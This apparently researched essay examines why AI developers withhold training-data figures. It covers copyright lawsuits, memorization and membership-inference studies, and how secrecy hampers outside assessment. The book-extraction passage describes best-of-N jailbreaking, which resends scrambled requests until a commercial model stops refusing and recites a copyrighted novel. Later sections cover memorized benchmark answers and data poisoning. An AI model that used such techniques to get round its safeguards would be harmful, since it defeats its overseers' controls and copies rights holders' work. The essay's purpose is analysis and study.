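In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup's order of June 2025 sets out how Anthropic built its library of books. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he took at least 5 million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a site that shares pirated books, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least 2 million more from a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping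 a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works.

The 7 million total counts files, including duplicates, while the 480,000 total counts works that met the settlement's conditions, such as copyright registration. Neither is the number of books in Claude's training data, because Anthropic chose subsets of its library for training.

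If Anthropic had used each of the 7 million pirated books once, they would have supplied at most about a trillion tokens, assuming 100,000 words per book and 1.4 tokens per word. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 15 times as many. The pirated books would therefore probably be a small part of a modern training run, and the court record doesn't measure the rest.

In January 2026, the Washington Post reported on thousands of newly unsealed pages from the *Bartz* record. They describe the scanning effort, which Anthropic called Project Panama, and the company's wish to keep it quiet. This adds a good deal of detail about how Anthropic acquired books, but again no token count for any Claude model.

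*Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors, exposed similar downloads. In February 2025 the plaintiffs told the court, citing Meta's internal records, that the company had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries through the search site Anna's Archive. This widely reported figure is almost useless for estimating how many tokens Meta trained on. If all the data were plain text, at about 6 bytes per word, it would come to 19 trillion tokens, more than the "15T+" that Meta reported for all of Llama 3's pretraining. Most of those bytes must be page images, layout and duplicate copies.

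Meta had tried to keep much of the evidence secret. Judge Vince Chhabria refused one of its requests in January 2025, writing that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not protect business secrets. He ruled for Meta that June, largely because the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments about harm to their sales. By then the public knew that Meta had used LibGen. The Llama 3 model card describes the training data as "publicly available online data".

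The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint includes precise figures, but they come from public datasets, not OpenAI's files. The newspaper's website was the fifth most common in OpenAI's list of domains for WebText, the training set for GPT-2, with 333,160 entries. It also supplied about 100 million of the roughly 156 billion tokens in a filtered version of Common Crawl from 2019, or under 0.1%. An exhibit reproduces 100 cases in which GPT-4 continued an article nearly word for word.

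OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers it controlled, under a confidentiality order. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers said they had spent over 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. The findings remain largely under seal. A January 2026 ruling requires OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, but these concern what the model produces for users, not how OpenAI trained it.

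A related suit by the Authors Guild revealed some information about Books1 and Books2, the two collections that OpenAI left unexplained in the GPT-3 paper. Filings unsealed in 2024 show that OpenAI stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them in 2022. The plaintiffs' lawyers believed the collections held more than 100,000 published books. The GPT-3 paper lists the two at 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, together enough for about 480,000 books of average length, so the lawyers' figure is plausible and perhaps low. This is a rare case where court evidence and a published token count cover the same data.

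### Reciting books

A model that can continue a novel word for word must have trained on those words. Researchers can use extraction tests to find such passages without the developer's cooperation.

Researchers can measure memorization in open-weight models without generating any text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens. To reach 50% overall, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. If it gave each one 30%, the product would be below one in 10^26, so luck can't explain a high score.

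The results varied enormously between books. Llama 3.1 70B reached the 50% level on passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The older Llama 1 65B reached that level on about 4% of the Harry Potter novel.

As that last number shows, a failed extraction is weak evidence that a book was not in the training data. *Sandman Slim* was in Books3, and Meta did not dispute that it had trained Llama on the plaintiffs' books, yet the model retained very little of the novel. Models memorize more of popular books because quotations, reviews and extra copies across the web repeat the same sentences many times in the training data. For the same reason, a single famous passage could have come from a fan site. Scattered quotations are a poor explanation when a model can reproduce nearly half of a novel, but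 the test still can't identify which copy the developer used.

Commercial services don't expose the probabilities, and their safeguards often block long quotations. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues worked around this in *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026). They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they sent many slightly scrambled versions of the request until it complied, a technique called best-of-N jailbreaking. Once the model started, they kept asking for more, then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact stretches of the output.

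| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

These percentages don't rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 also eventually refused to continue, so its 4% may reflect better safeguards rather than its training. The other three results are strong evidence that the developers trained on the book's text, but they don't show how many other books the developers used.

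### Membership inference

Most training documents affect a model too weakly for it to reproduce them. Membership inference tries to detect these weak effects. In the simplest version, a researcher measures how well the model predicts a document and treats unusually good predictions as a sign that the document was in the training data. Researchers usually judge such a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training document higher than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

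For a while the results looked promising. In 2023, Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, because an unseen document tends to contain a few words with very low probability. They tested it with Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 as training documents and articles about events in 2023 as unseen ones. The average AUC was about 0.72, and on a similar test with books it was 0.88.

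The two groups differ in more than whether the model saw them. For example, an article that mentions 2023 is obviously from 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr built classifiers that used dates and word choice but not the language model. On the book test, such a classifier scored about 0.9, slightly better than Min-K% Prob. On the Wikipedia test, one identified over 90% of the training documents at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the best published method found fewer than half. Because the published methods did worse than classifiers with no access to the model, their scores on these tests don't show that they detect training.

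Duan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison the same year. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, and took the seen and unseen documents from one collection that its creators had split at random. Without differences in date or style to separate the two groups, most methods scored below 0.6, barely better than chance. One reason is that large models are usually trained on each document only once or twice, among billions of others. Another is that an "unseen" news story may share whole paragraphs with a training document.

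Methods that use more compute do somewhat better. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues trained many reference models, some with a given document and some without, and compared how the two groups treated it, but the AUC stayed under 0.7 in realistic conditions. An outsider couldn't repeat this on a commercial model, because it requires training many similar models from scratch.

Pooling documents helps more. If a publisher has a thousand articles, the faint signals from each can add up to a clear one. Maini and colleagues developed such a test, called dataset inference, and reported no false positives on the collections they tried. But the test needs comparable text that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts from the same writers and period, and few copyright owners have kept a suitable set.

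A study of technical books shows how such evidence works in practice. In 2025 Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss gave OpenAI's models paragraphs from 34 books by the publisher O'Reilly Media, each hidden among three paraphrases, and asked which was the original. On paragraphs from behind the publisher's paywall, GPT-4o's results gave an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o mini, which has the same knowledge cutoff, scored about 0.5. The comparison was meant to rule out differences in the age of the books, and it partly does. Smaller models also memorize less, however, so GPT-4o mini could have trained on the same books and forgotten them. (One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher.)

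### Clues in the tokenizer

Many developers publish their tokenizer even when they withhold the model, and the tokenizer contains some information about the data it was trained on. Most build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The merges are listed in the order they were made, so the list shows which pair was most common at each step.

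In 2024, Hayase and colleagues used this order to estimate what kinds of text the sample contained. Pairs that are common in Python code are rare in French, so a merge that appears early in the list is evidence for one kind of text over another. They wrote an equation for each step and looked for the mixture of languages that best fitted the whole list. They estimated that computer code made up about 60% of the text used to train the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, and that languages other than English made up 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no such breakdown for those models.

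Developers often build the tokenizer first, though, from a sample that may differ from the model's training data. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who posted constantly in a forum devoted to counting. The name was common in the tokenizer's sample, but GPT-3 models that used the same vocabulary behaved erratically when people typed it, probably because it was nearly absent from their training data.

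The method also can't measure how much text a developer had. Ten times as much text in the same proportions would make every pair occur ten times as often, so the order of merges would stay the same.

The other methods can show that a developer used a particular work or source, but none of them measures the total token count. Even a perfect membership test wouldn't measure it. A researcher could test a random sample of pages from a web archive, find that 30% were in the training data, and multiply that share by the archive's size. This estimate would miss licensed collections, scanned books, user conversations and synthetic text, because nobody outside the company has a list of them to sample from. It would also count each page once, even if the model had trained on it several times.

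## Why developers withhold the figures

Developers who have explained why they withhold these figures have mostly cited competition, followed by safety. Outsiders suspect that developers also fear lawsuits and worry about how the figures would look to customers, but the evidence for these motives is mainly circumstantial.

### Competition

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models like GPT-4 as its reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, compute and data. OpenAI didn't say in the report which reason mattered more, but Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, did in interviews. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reports that Sutskever said "it is simply a competitive environment" and that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement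 quickly.

Sutskever gave Vincent a longer answer the same week, reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. Safety was also a reason, he said, but "not yet as salient." He ranked the two reasons the same way in a clip published six weeks later, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023).

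When Vincent asked whether legal liability was another reason for withholding the training data, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. A rival would probably find one far more useful than the other.

Suppose a closed developer announced that its new model had 2 trillion total parameters, 100 billion of them active, and that it had pretrained the model on 60 trillion tokens. A competitor could then calculate the following.

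| From | A competitor could calculate |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2 terabytes of memory at one byte per weight, or at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each |
| Active parameters | About 200 billion operations for each token the model generates |
| Active parameters and tokens | 3.6e25 FLOP of pretraining, or 30 million GPU hours at the rate DeepSeek-V3 achieved |
| The same, at an assumed $2 per GPU hour | About $60 million for the final pretraining run |
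| Tokens divided by active parameters | 600, against 400 for DeepSeek-V3 |

The cost figures would help the competitor decide whether it could afford to build a similar model and roughly estimate the developer's profit on each answer. The ratio of tokens to parameters would show how far the developer had gone in training a smaller model for longer to save on serving costs. Figures for successive versions would be even more useful. If the developer tripled its tokens between two versions but kept the model the same size, the competitor could infer that the developer's experiments favoured more data over more parameters, and might skip some of those experiments.

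OpenAI did publish something about diminishing returns in the GPT-4 report, even though it withheld the compute. Shortly after training began, it predicted the model's final error from much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It used a curve of this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The exponent b is negative and determines how fast the error falls toward c as compute grows. If b were −0.1, each doubling of compute would remove about 7% of the error above c. OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. This hides the actual amounts but doesn't change b, so a competitor could estimate b from the plot.

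With the missing compute figure, that competitor could have labeled the horizontal axis in FLOP. It still could not have compared its own models directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measured the error on its private code.

The rivals OpenAI was worried about may also know more than the public, including customers and academics. Inflection AI implied that it knew GPT-4's compute, though it may have been repeating a rumour, and engineers move between these companies.

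xAI made the competition argument at much greater length in January 2026, in its lawsuit against California. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is a document written to win a case, but it does explain how a rival might use the information. Its example is legal data. Many developers would think to collect rulings from court websites, and fewer would think of Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office. A company that used the less obvious sources would have an advantage until competitors found out and collected the same material. xAI makes similar claims about how it mixes public with private data, how it balances text, images and audio, and how it cleans the results.

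These claims are plausible because finding a good mixture takes experiments. If a developer tried 200 mixtures, each on a model trained with a thousandth of the final compute, the trials would cost a fifth as much as the final run, or about $12 million for the model in the table. A rival that learned the best proportions tested would save most of that money and could start sooner.

xAI also calls the amount of data a trade secret. It argues that competitors who knew the size of its datasets could work out what they themselves lack. That doesn't follow. A company with 20 trillion tokens that learned xAI had 30 trillion would know it was 10 trillion short, but not whether the missing text was case law, Japanese fiction or more copies of Wikipedia. It would learn that a competitor had found so much text worth using, which has some value, though nothing like the value of a list.

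LawAI points out that trade-secret law makes a similar distinction. Companies can more easily protect "nuts and bolts" information, such as manufacturing instructions or a recipe, because a competitor can copy it directly. General information reveals less, so it is harder to claim as a secret. xAI had difficulty in court partly because it described its datasets only in general terms.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements under the same law without suing, which he thinks could weaken xAI's claim. Their statements suggest that a company can comply without revealing secrets. But they describe the amount of data only as "trillions" and "billions" of tokens, so they are poor evidence that disclosing an exact count would be harmless.

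Two models with the same size and token count can also differ greatly in quality. In Li's data, newer models did better on a science test than older ones of the same size. A competitor that copied only a good model's size and token count would miss whatever produced those gains. Sutskever's argument is therefore strong for data sources, mixtures and training methods, but modest for the two totals, and it is strongest for the company in the lead.

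### Lawsuits

Vincent reported that others had suggested legal liability as a motive. Sutskever described training data as technology but did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that its data contained no pirated material. His silence is weak evidence that the data contained any, since a company's lawyers would probably advise silence either way.

Disclosing training data could help copyright owners sue. They have to allege that the developer copied particular works, and a list of sources makes that much easier. The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI, for example, drew on a list of web domains that OpenAI had published for GPT-2's training set. Without such a list, an owner has to look for traces of the works in the model's output, and most documents leave very few.

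A token count alone is of almost no use to a plaintiff. Nobody could identify an author from the fact that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. American law also sets statutory damages for each work infringed, so a court would need to know how many works the developer had copied, and it couldn't calculate that from the number of tokens.

A count broken down by type of text would be riskier to disclose. If a developer reported 5 trillion unique tokens from books, that would be about 36 million books of average length, five times the number of copies Anthropic took from pirate libraries. Lawyers would immediately ask where the developer got the books.

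OpenAI's GPT-3 paper fits this pattern, since it gave the totals but did not explain the two book collections. If OpenAI was worried about copyright, the omission suggests that its concern was disclosing where the books came from, not the totals. A wish to keep a good collection from competitors would explain the omission equally well.

Privacy claims also depend on knowing where the training data came from. Shen and colleagues note that current laws require developers to disclose whether their data includes personal information, which gives consumers only a general idea of what is in it. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their own records would need membership access, meaning a way to check whether specific records are in the data. Parameter count is weakly related to privacy, because larger models tend to memorize more, but a claimant would do better to test the model for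 the record in question.

Secrecy gives a developer only partial protection once a case is under way. xAI argues that courts regard training data as valuable, citing orders that kept such data confidential, including one in a case against OpenAI. The orders also show that plaintiffs can sometimes see the data. Withholding the sources mainly protects a developer earlier, when an author is still trying to find out whether there are grounds to sue.

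The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that does not develop models, objects to disclosure for a different reason. In an article republished by Techdirt as *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), it opposes a bill that would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they trained on. These works are hard to identify because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of them. A software company can register its code without making it public, and a story on a message forum may not show who owns it. The foundation expects large companies to hire compliance staff and small ones to give up.

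This is a good argument against requiring a list of copyrighted works. It doesn't explain why a developer would leave out the websites it crawled most, which it can identify without knowing who owns each page. It also doesn't apply to the token count, which the developer needs to plan the training run.

OpenAI has since become more willing to talk about piracy. In the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it filtered the training data for domains known for persistent copyright infringement, using the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as one signal. This falls short of the definite statement Vincent asked for, and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI may have better filters than it did in 2023. But it describes this filter, which would help it in court, in more detail than the sites it crawled.

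### Theft, imitation and a faster race

OpenAI cited "safety implications" in 2023 but did not explain how disclosing a parameter count could be dangerous. Sutskever's fuller argument was mostly about releasing models. At Stanford he imagined a system that could set up a biological research laboratory on its own, including renting the space and hiring the technicians, and said it would be irresponsible to open-source anything so capable. He accepted the main counterargument, that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but thought that at some level of capability the danger would outweigh this benefit.

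Someone with a model's weights can run it and remove its safeguards, but knowing its parameter count doesn't let them do either. Sutskever gave a reason that applies more directly to the figures when he told Kahn that, as models grew more capable, safety would require companies to limit information about how they made them. That argument applies to a model's size only if knowing the size would help someone build or steal a dangerous system.

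In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that spies, probably Chinese, were trying to steal American companies' methods. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes his remark about "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he assumed some attempts had already succeeded.

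Amodei made these remarks while asking the US government for help against espionage. They suggest what he thinks is worth stealing, but they don't explain why Anthropic withholds Claude's size. A few lines of code might describe a training method that makes every later model cheaper, and knowing that the resulting model has, say, 2 trillion parameters doesn't reveal that method.

Publishing the parameter count would do little to help someone steal the weights. A thief could use it to estimate how large the files are, and so how long they would take to copy, but anyone who had reached the files could see their size anyway. A company that wants to imitate a model by training on its answers needs a great many answers, but it doesn't need the parameter count.

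The race argument is the most serious of the three. If a leading developer announced how much compute its best model took, governments and rival companies would know what they had to build to catch up. A surprisingly low figure might draw in newcomers who had thought they couldn't afford to compete. DeepSeek's published GPU hours had some of this effect, since they suggested that a strong model took much less compute than many people had assumed.

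OpenAI's conduct makes it harder to believe that it withholds the figures for safety. Constellation Research reports that the company announced it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a named site. A government planning a rival programme would find that at least as useful as a parameter count. OpenAI announced this when it launched its first model with critical cybersecurity capability, to which Sutskever's safety argument should have applied more strongly than to GPT-4.

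The gpt-oss models are a better test of the motive for withholding figures, because anyone can already run them, copy them or count their parameters. An exact token count could hardly have made them more dangerous, yet OpenAI withheld it, along with the sources of the training data. Safety is a poor explanation for that choice, and competition and liability are better ones, at least for the sources.

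Sutskever told Vincent that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. By early 2025 his former colleague Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side of History'* (2025). Altman's comments show that OpenAI's leaders had not settled the question, but they don't refute the safety argument, which concerned models more powerful than those of 2025.

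Safety concerns may justify withholding a figure from the public, but they are a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator or trusted auditor who would keep it confidential. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. EU regulators can now request a model's size and compute, and must keep them confidential.

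### How the numbers look to customers

Developers may also withhold a model's size because disclosing it would make the product harder to sell. This is an inference from their incentives. Sutskever, Amodei and xAI did not give it as a reason in the statements quoted here.

A buyer could easily misread a parameter count. DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash performs about as well as V4-Pro with far fewer parameters, so a buyer who ranked the two by size would undervalue V4.1-Flash. They might also compare one company's total count with another's active count. xAI made the related argument in its motion that consumers care much more about how well a model performs than about technical details of its training data. That is probably true of most chatbot users. But a developer worried about misreadings could add a sentence of explanation, as DeepSeek does when it lists the parts of V4.1-Flash separately.

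Disclosing a model's size would make a high price harder to justify. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of running it. If customers knew that a closed model had the same number of active parameters but cost ten times as much, they would want to know why. The developer would have to explain the difference, and might have a good reason, such as better training.

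Disclosing a model's size could also reveal that it is smaller than the one it replaces. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Customers who had heard for years that larger models were better might have taken it for a cheaper substitute, even if it was excellently engineered. OpenAI had encouraged this view of size to some extent. Jakub Pachocki, one of its researchers, told Kahn that GPT-4 seemed to be more accurate partly because it was larger, although the company would not say how large it was.

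Two months before that launch, Altman had complained that people expected GPT-4 to be a machine with general intelligence. Kahn quotes him as saying that they were "begging to be disappointed". He was trying to lower expectations and did not connect them with the decision to withhold the model's size. Publishing the size would have either added a definite figure to the rumours or ended them.

Elon Musk has posted the sizes of several Grok models, including one much smaller than its predecessors, which is evidence against a general rule that developers keep model sizes secret. A small model that performs well can also be good publicity, so a company's preference for secrecy may depend on what it wants customers to notice. OpenAI publicised Astra's 100,000 GPUs, an impressive figure that can't be converted into a price per token or compared with the size of GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have chosen the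 figure for that reason, or it may just have been promoting its new data centre.

### Developers that publish both figures

DeepSeek publishes parameter and token counts for its main models, and Meta published both for Llama 3.1. The two companies released the weights, so hiding the parameter counts would have been pointless. They could still have withheld the token counts, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

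DeepSeek had a good reason to publish V3's figures. Its reputation rests partly on doing more with less computing, which readers can appreciate only by comparing its figures with other companies'. DeepSeek was also still catching up with the leaders, so its figures described something they could already do. Followers can learn more from a leader's figures, which show what the next step requires. The competition argument for withholding figures is therefore stronger for OpenAI in March 2023 than for DeepSeek in December 2024.

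Competition is not the whole explanation, because developers also withhold the figures for models that have fallen behind. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and people can download better models for free. Knowing its size would do little to help a competitor build a leading model today, yet the public still depends on leaks for it. Ongoing copyright cases over OpenAI's older models might explain why the company still withholds details of their training data, but they hardly explain why it withholds the number of parameters. Perhaps it sees no benefit in publishing old figures.

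A developer can keep its model's weights closed and still publish the figures. The company Writer disclosed its closed model's basic properties, data size and compute, though it has business customers and low training costs, so its position differs from OpenAI's.

Open developers disclose much less about what was in their training data. Wan and colleagues class DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as relatively opaque despite their open weights. All three earned credit for disclosing the size of their training data, but not for any of its other properties. One would expect this pattern if revealing sources were much riskier for a developer than revealing totals, but it doesn't show whether the risk comes from competitors or from lawsuits.

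Some of the secrecy may exist because no one rewards disclosure. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation in scores on their index to company choice. They found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored near the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to do much better. A company that was alone in publishing its figures would give competitors information and get none in return.

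Requiring every developer to publish at the same time would remove some of that disadvantage, since each leader would see the others' numbers. Smaller rivals and companies outside the law's reach would still learn more than they gave away. The loss to the leaders looks small for exact parameter and token counts, but would be considerably larger for data sources and mixtures.

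## What secrecy does to outside assessment

Secrecy about a closed model's size and training data hides why the model is better than the last one, which forecasters need to know, and whether its training data included the questions used to test it. It also makes it harder to find dangers that come from particular training documents. It does little to hide what the model can do today, because anyone with an account can test it.

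### Why a model improved

Suppose a developer's new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on a science exam. The new model may be larger, or trained on more or better text. It may also use more computation for each answer. A reasoning model that writes out ten times as many steps, for example, uses about ten times the compute. Customers can often see how many tokens they have paid for, but they would need the active parameter count to calculate how much computation those tokens took.

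These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the gain came from a larger training run, the next gain depends mainly on how many chips the developer can get. If it came from longer reasoning, further gains make every answer more expensive. If it came from better training text, more such text might be hard to find, or it might let a much smaller model match the larger one within months.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, illustrates the problem. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a GPT-5 built on this pattern would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

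Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With new methods for training reasoning models, tripling post-training compute could then improve performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new methods matches a GPT-4.5 that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

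OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't do so because it would have needed more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. This account is reasonable, but it rests on guesses about OpenAI's motives and on Epoch AI's own estimates of compute, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model.

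Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, even though some people took GPT-5's smaller training run as a sign that scaling was dead. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training becomes $2 billion after a year. Post-training would soon take up much of the budget, and developers could then keep up the pace only by increasing total compute. A forecaster who saw only GPT-5's test scores could not have noticed this limit.

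A year later, the public still can't fully check Epoch AI's prediction. OpenAI has announced that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes the prediction look right, but it hasn't published how long they ran. Forecasters normally learn by comparing a prediction with the result, but here they can only compare it with another estimate.

Trends in the largest training runs can mislead outside analysts. Epoch AI found that the compute for these runs was growing about fivefold a year. Anyone who applied that rate to the best models would have expected them to use 56 times GPT-4's compute after two and a half years. Most used less than three times GPT-4's compute, because the models trained with the most compute weren't always the best.

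Even an official compute figure could have given the wrong impression of GPT-5. Training compute usually means the compute used in the final training run, but Epoch AI reports, based on media accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments. The published figure would have fallen even though, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated some of its training data. A compute figure is much more useful if the developer explains what it covers.

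Developers can publish other evidence about where gains come from. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's release in November of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If OpenAI measured its models on the same text before post-training, the results could help outsiders distinguish pretraining gains from later ones without revealing any model's size.

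### Tests the model has already seen

A high test score means less if the test's questions, or near copies of them, were in the training data. The share of questions for which this is true is called train-test overlap. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their 2025 index adequately disclosed it, including IBM, which scored highest in the index. Twelve of the 13 published results on their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests.

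A developer can measure overlap by searching its training data for each test question, then scoring the questions it finds separately from the rest. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. If 100 of the questions were in its training data and it got 95 of those right, it answered 305 of the other 400 correctly, or about 76%. The 76% score is a better guide to how the model will do on new questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper included such a comparison in 2020. Publishing one would tell competitors almost nothing about the developer's sources, so the trade-secret argument is weak here.

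The best recent evidence of overlap between training data and test problems comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real Python software projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed.

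OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Many of the hidden tests checked for something the bug report didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gave the function any other name would fail.

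That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so the best score was already close to the most that skill alone could be expected to achieve. A much higher score would require luck or prior exposure to the answers.

OpenAI found signs of prior knowledge in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting called "edit_only" and dated it to about version 4.1 of the software. The hidden tests required this setting, but the problem didn't clearly ask for it.

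OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with 15 turns to draw out what each had memorized. Each model reproduced either the original repair or exact details of the problem in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

The 31 suspicious solutions amount to 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Prior exposure could therefore be large enough to explain a difference that companies were advertising as progress. This doesn't show that memory caused the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

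The audit still doesn't establish how many of the problems were in any model's training data. Questioning a model can reveal that it has seen a problem, but a model can also be unable to repeat a text it trained on, as with books. OpenAI had to question Anthropic's and Google's models because it can't search their training data. It could have searched its own, but the article gives no count for GPT-5.2.

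Switching to a new test helps only for a while. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro after the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of exposure with the new test. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older test "Flawed".

Test writers can also keep their questions private, as OpenAI has done with GDPval, its test of tasks written by experts in various occupations. This reduces the chance that a model has seen the questions, but outsiders can't inspect them for flaws. When a model's developer also owns the test, outsiders have to take the company's word that the model hasn't seen the questions and that the questions are sound.

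### Filtering, poisoning and inherited traits

A safety researcher can infer very little from a model's parameter count about what the model learned from dangerous text. A developer might claim that, before pretraining, it removed instructions for making a virus more infectious. If it succeeded, the model lacks that knowledge. This is safer than having the knowledge and refusing to share it, because people sometimes get around refusals.

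If an outsider asks the finished model about the virus and gets no useful answer, they still can't tell whether the training data filter worked, because the model may have been trained on the instructions without memorizing them, or it may have learned to refuse.

An outside assessor given a sample of the training data could still miss dangerous documents. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would make about 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If a filter had missed 1,000 dangerous ones, a random sample of a million documents would have about a one in 15 chance of containing any of them. The developer could also hand over real training data but leave out the worst part. Shen and colleagues note that it is hard for an assessor to establish that a developer has disclosed everything without knowing what to look for.

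A written account of the filter also has limits. Orr points out that developers build datasets through repeated, improvised decisions and then document the process as if it had been orderly. For example, a developer might have loosened an early filter because it removed too much useful biology. An evaluator would need the records of that change and the ability to search the whole dataset.

#### How few documents it takes

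Attackers can also deliberately add harmful documents to training data, which researchers call data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested how many documents an attacker would need. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

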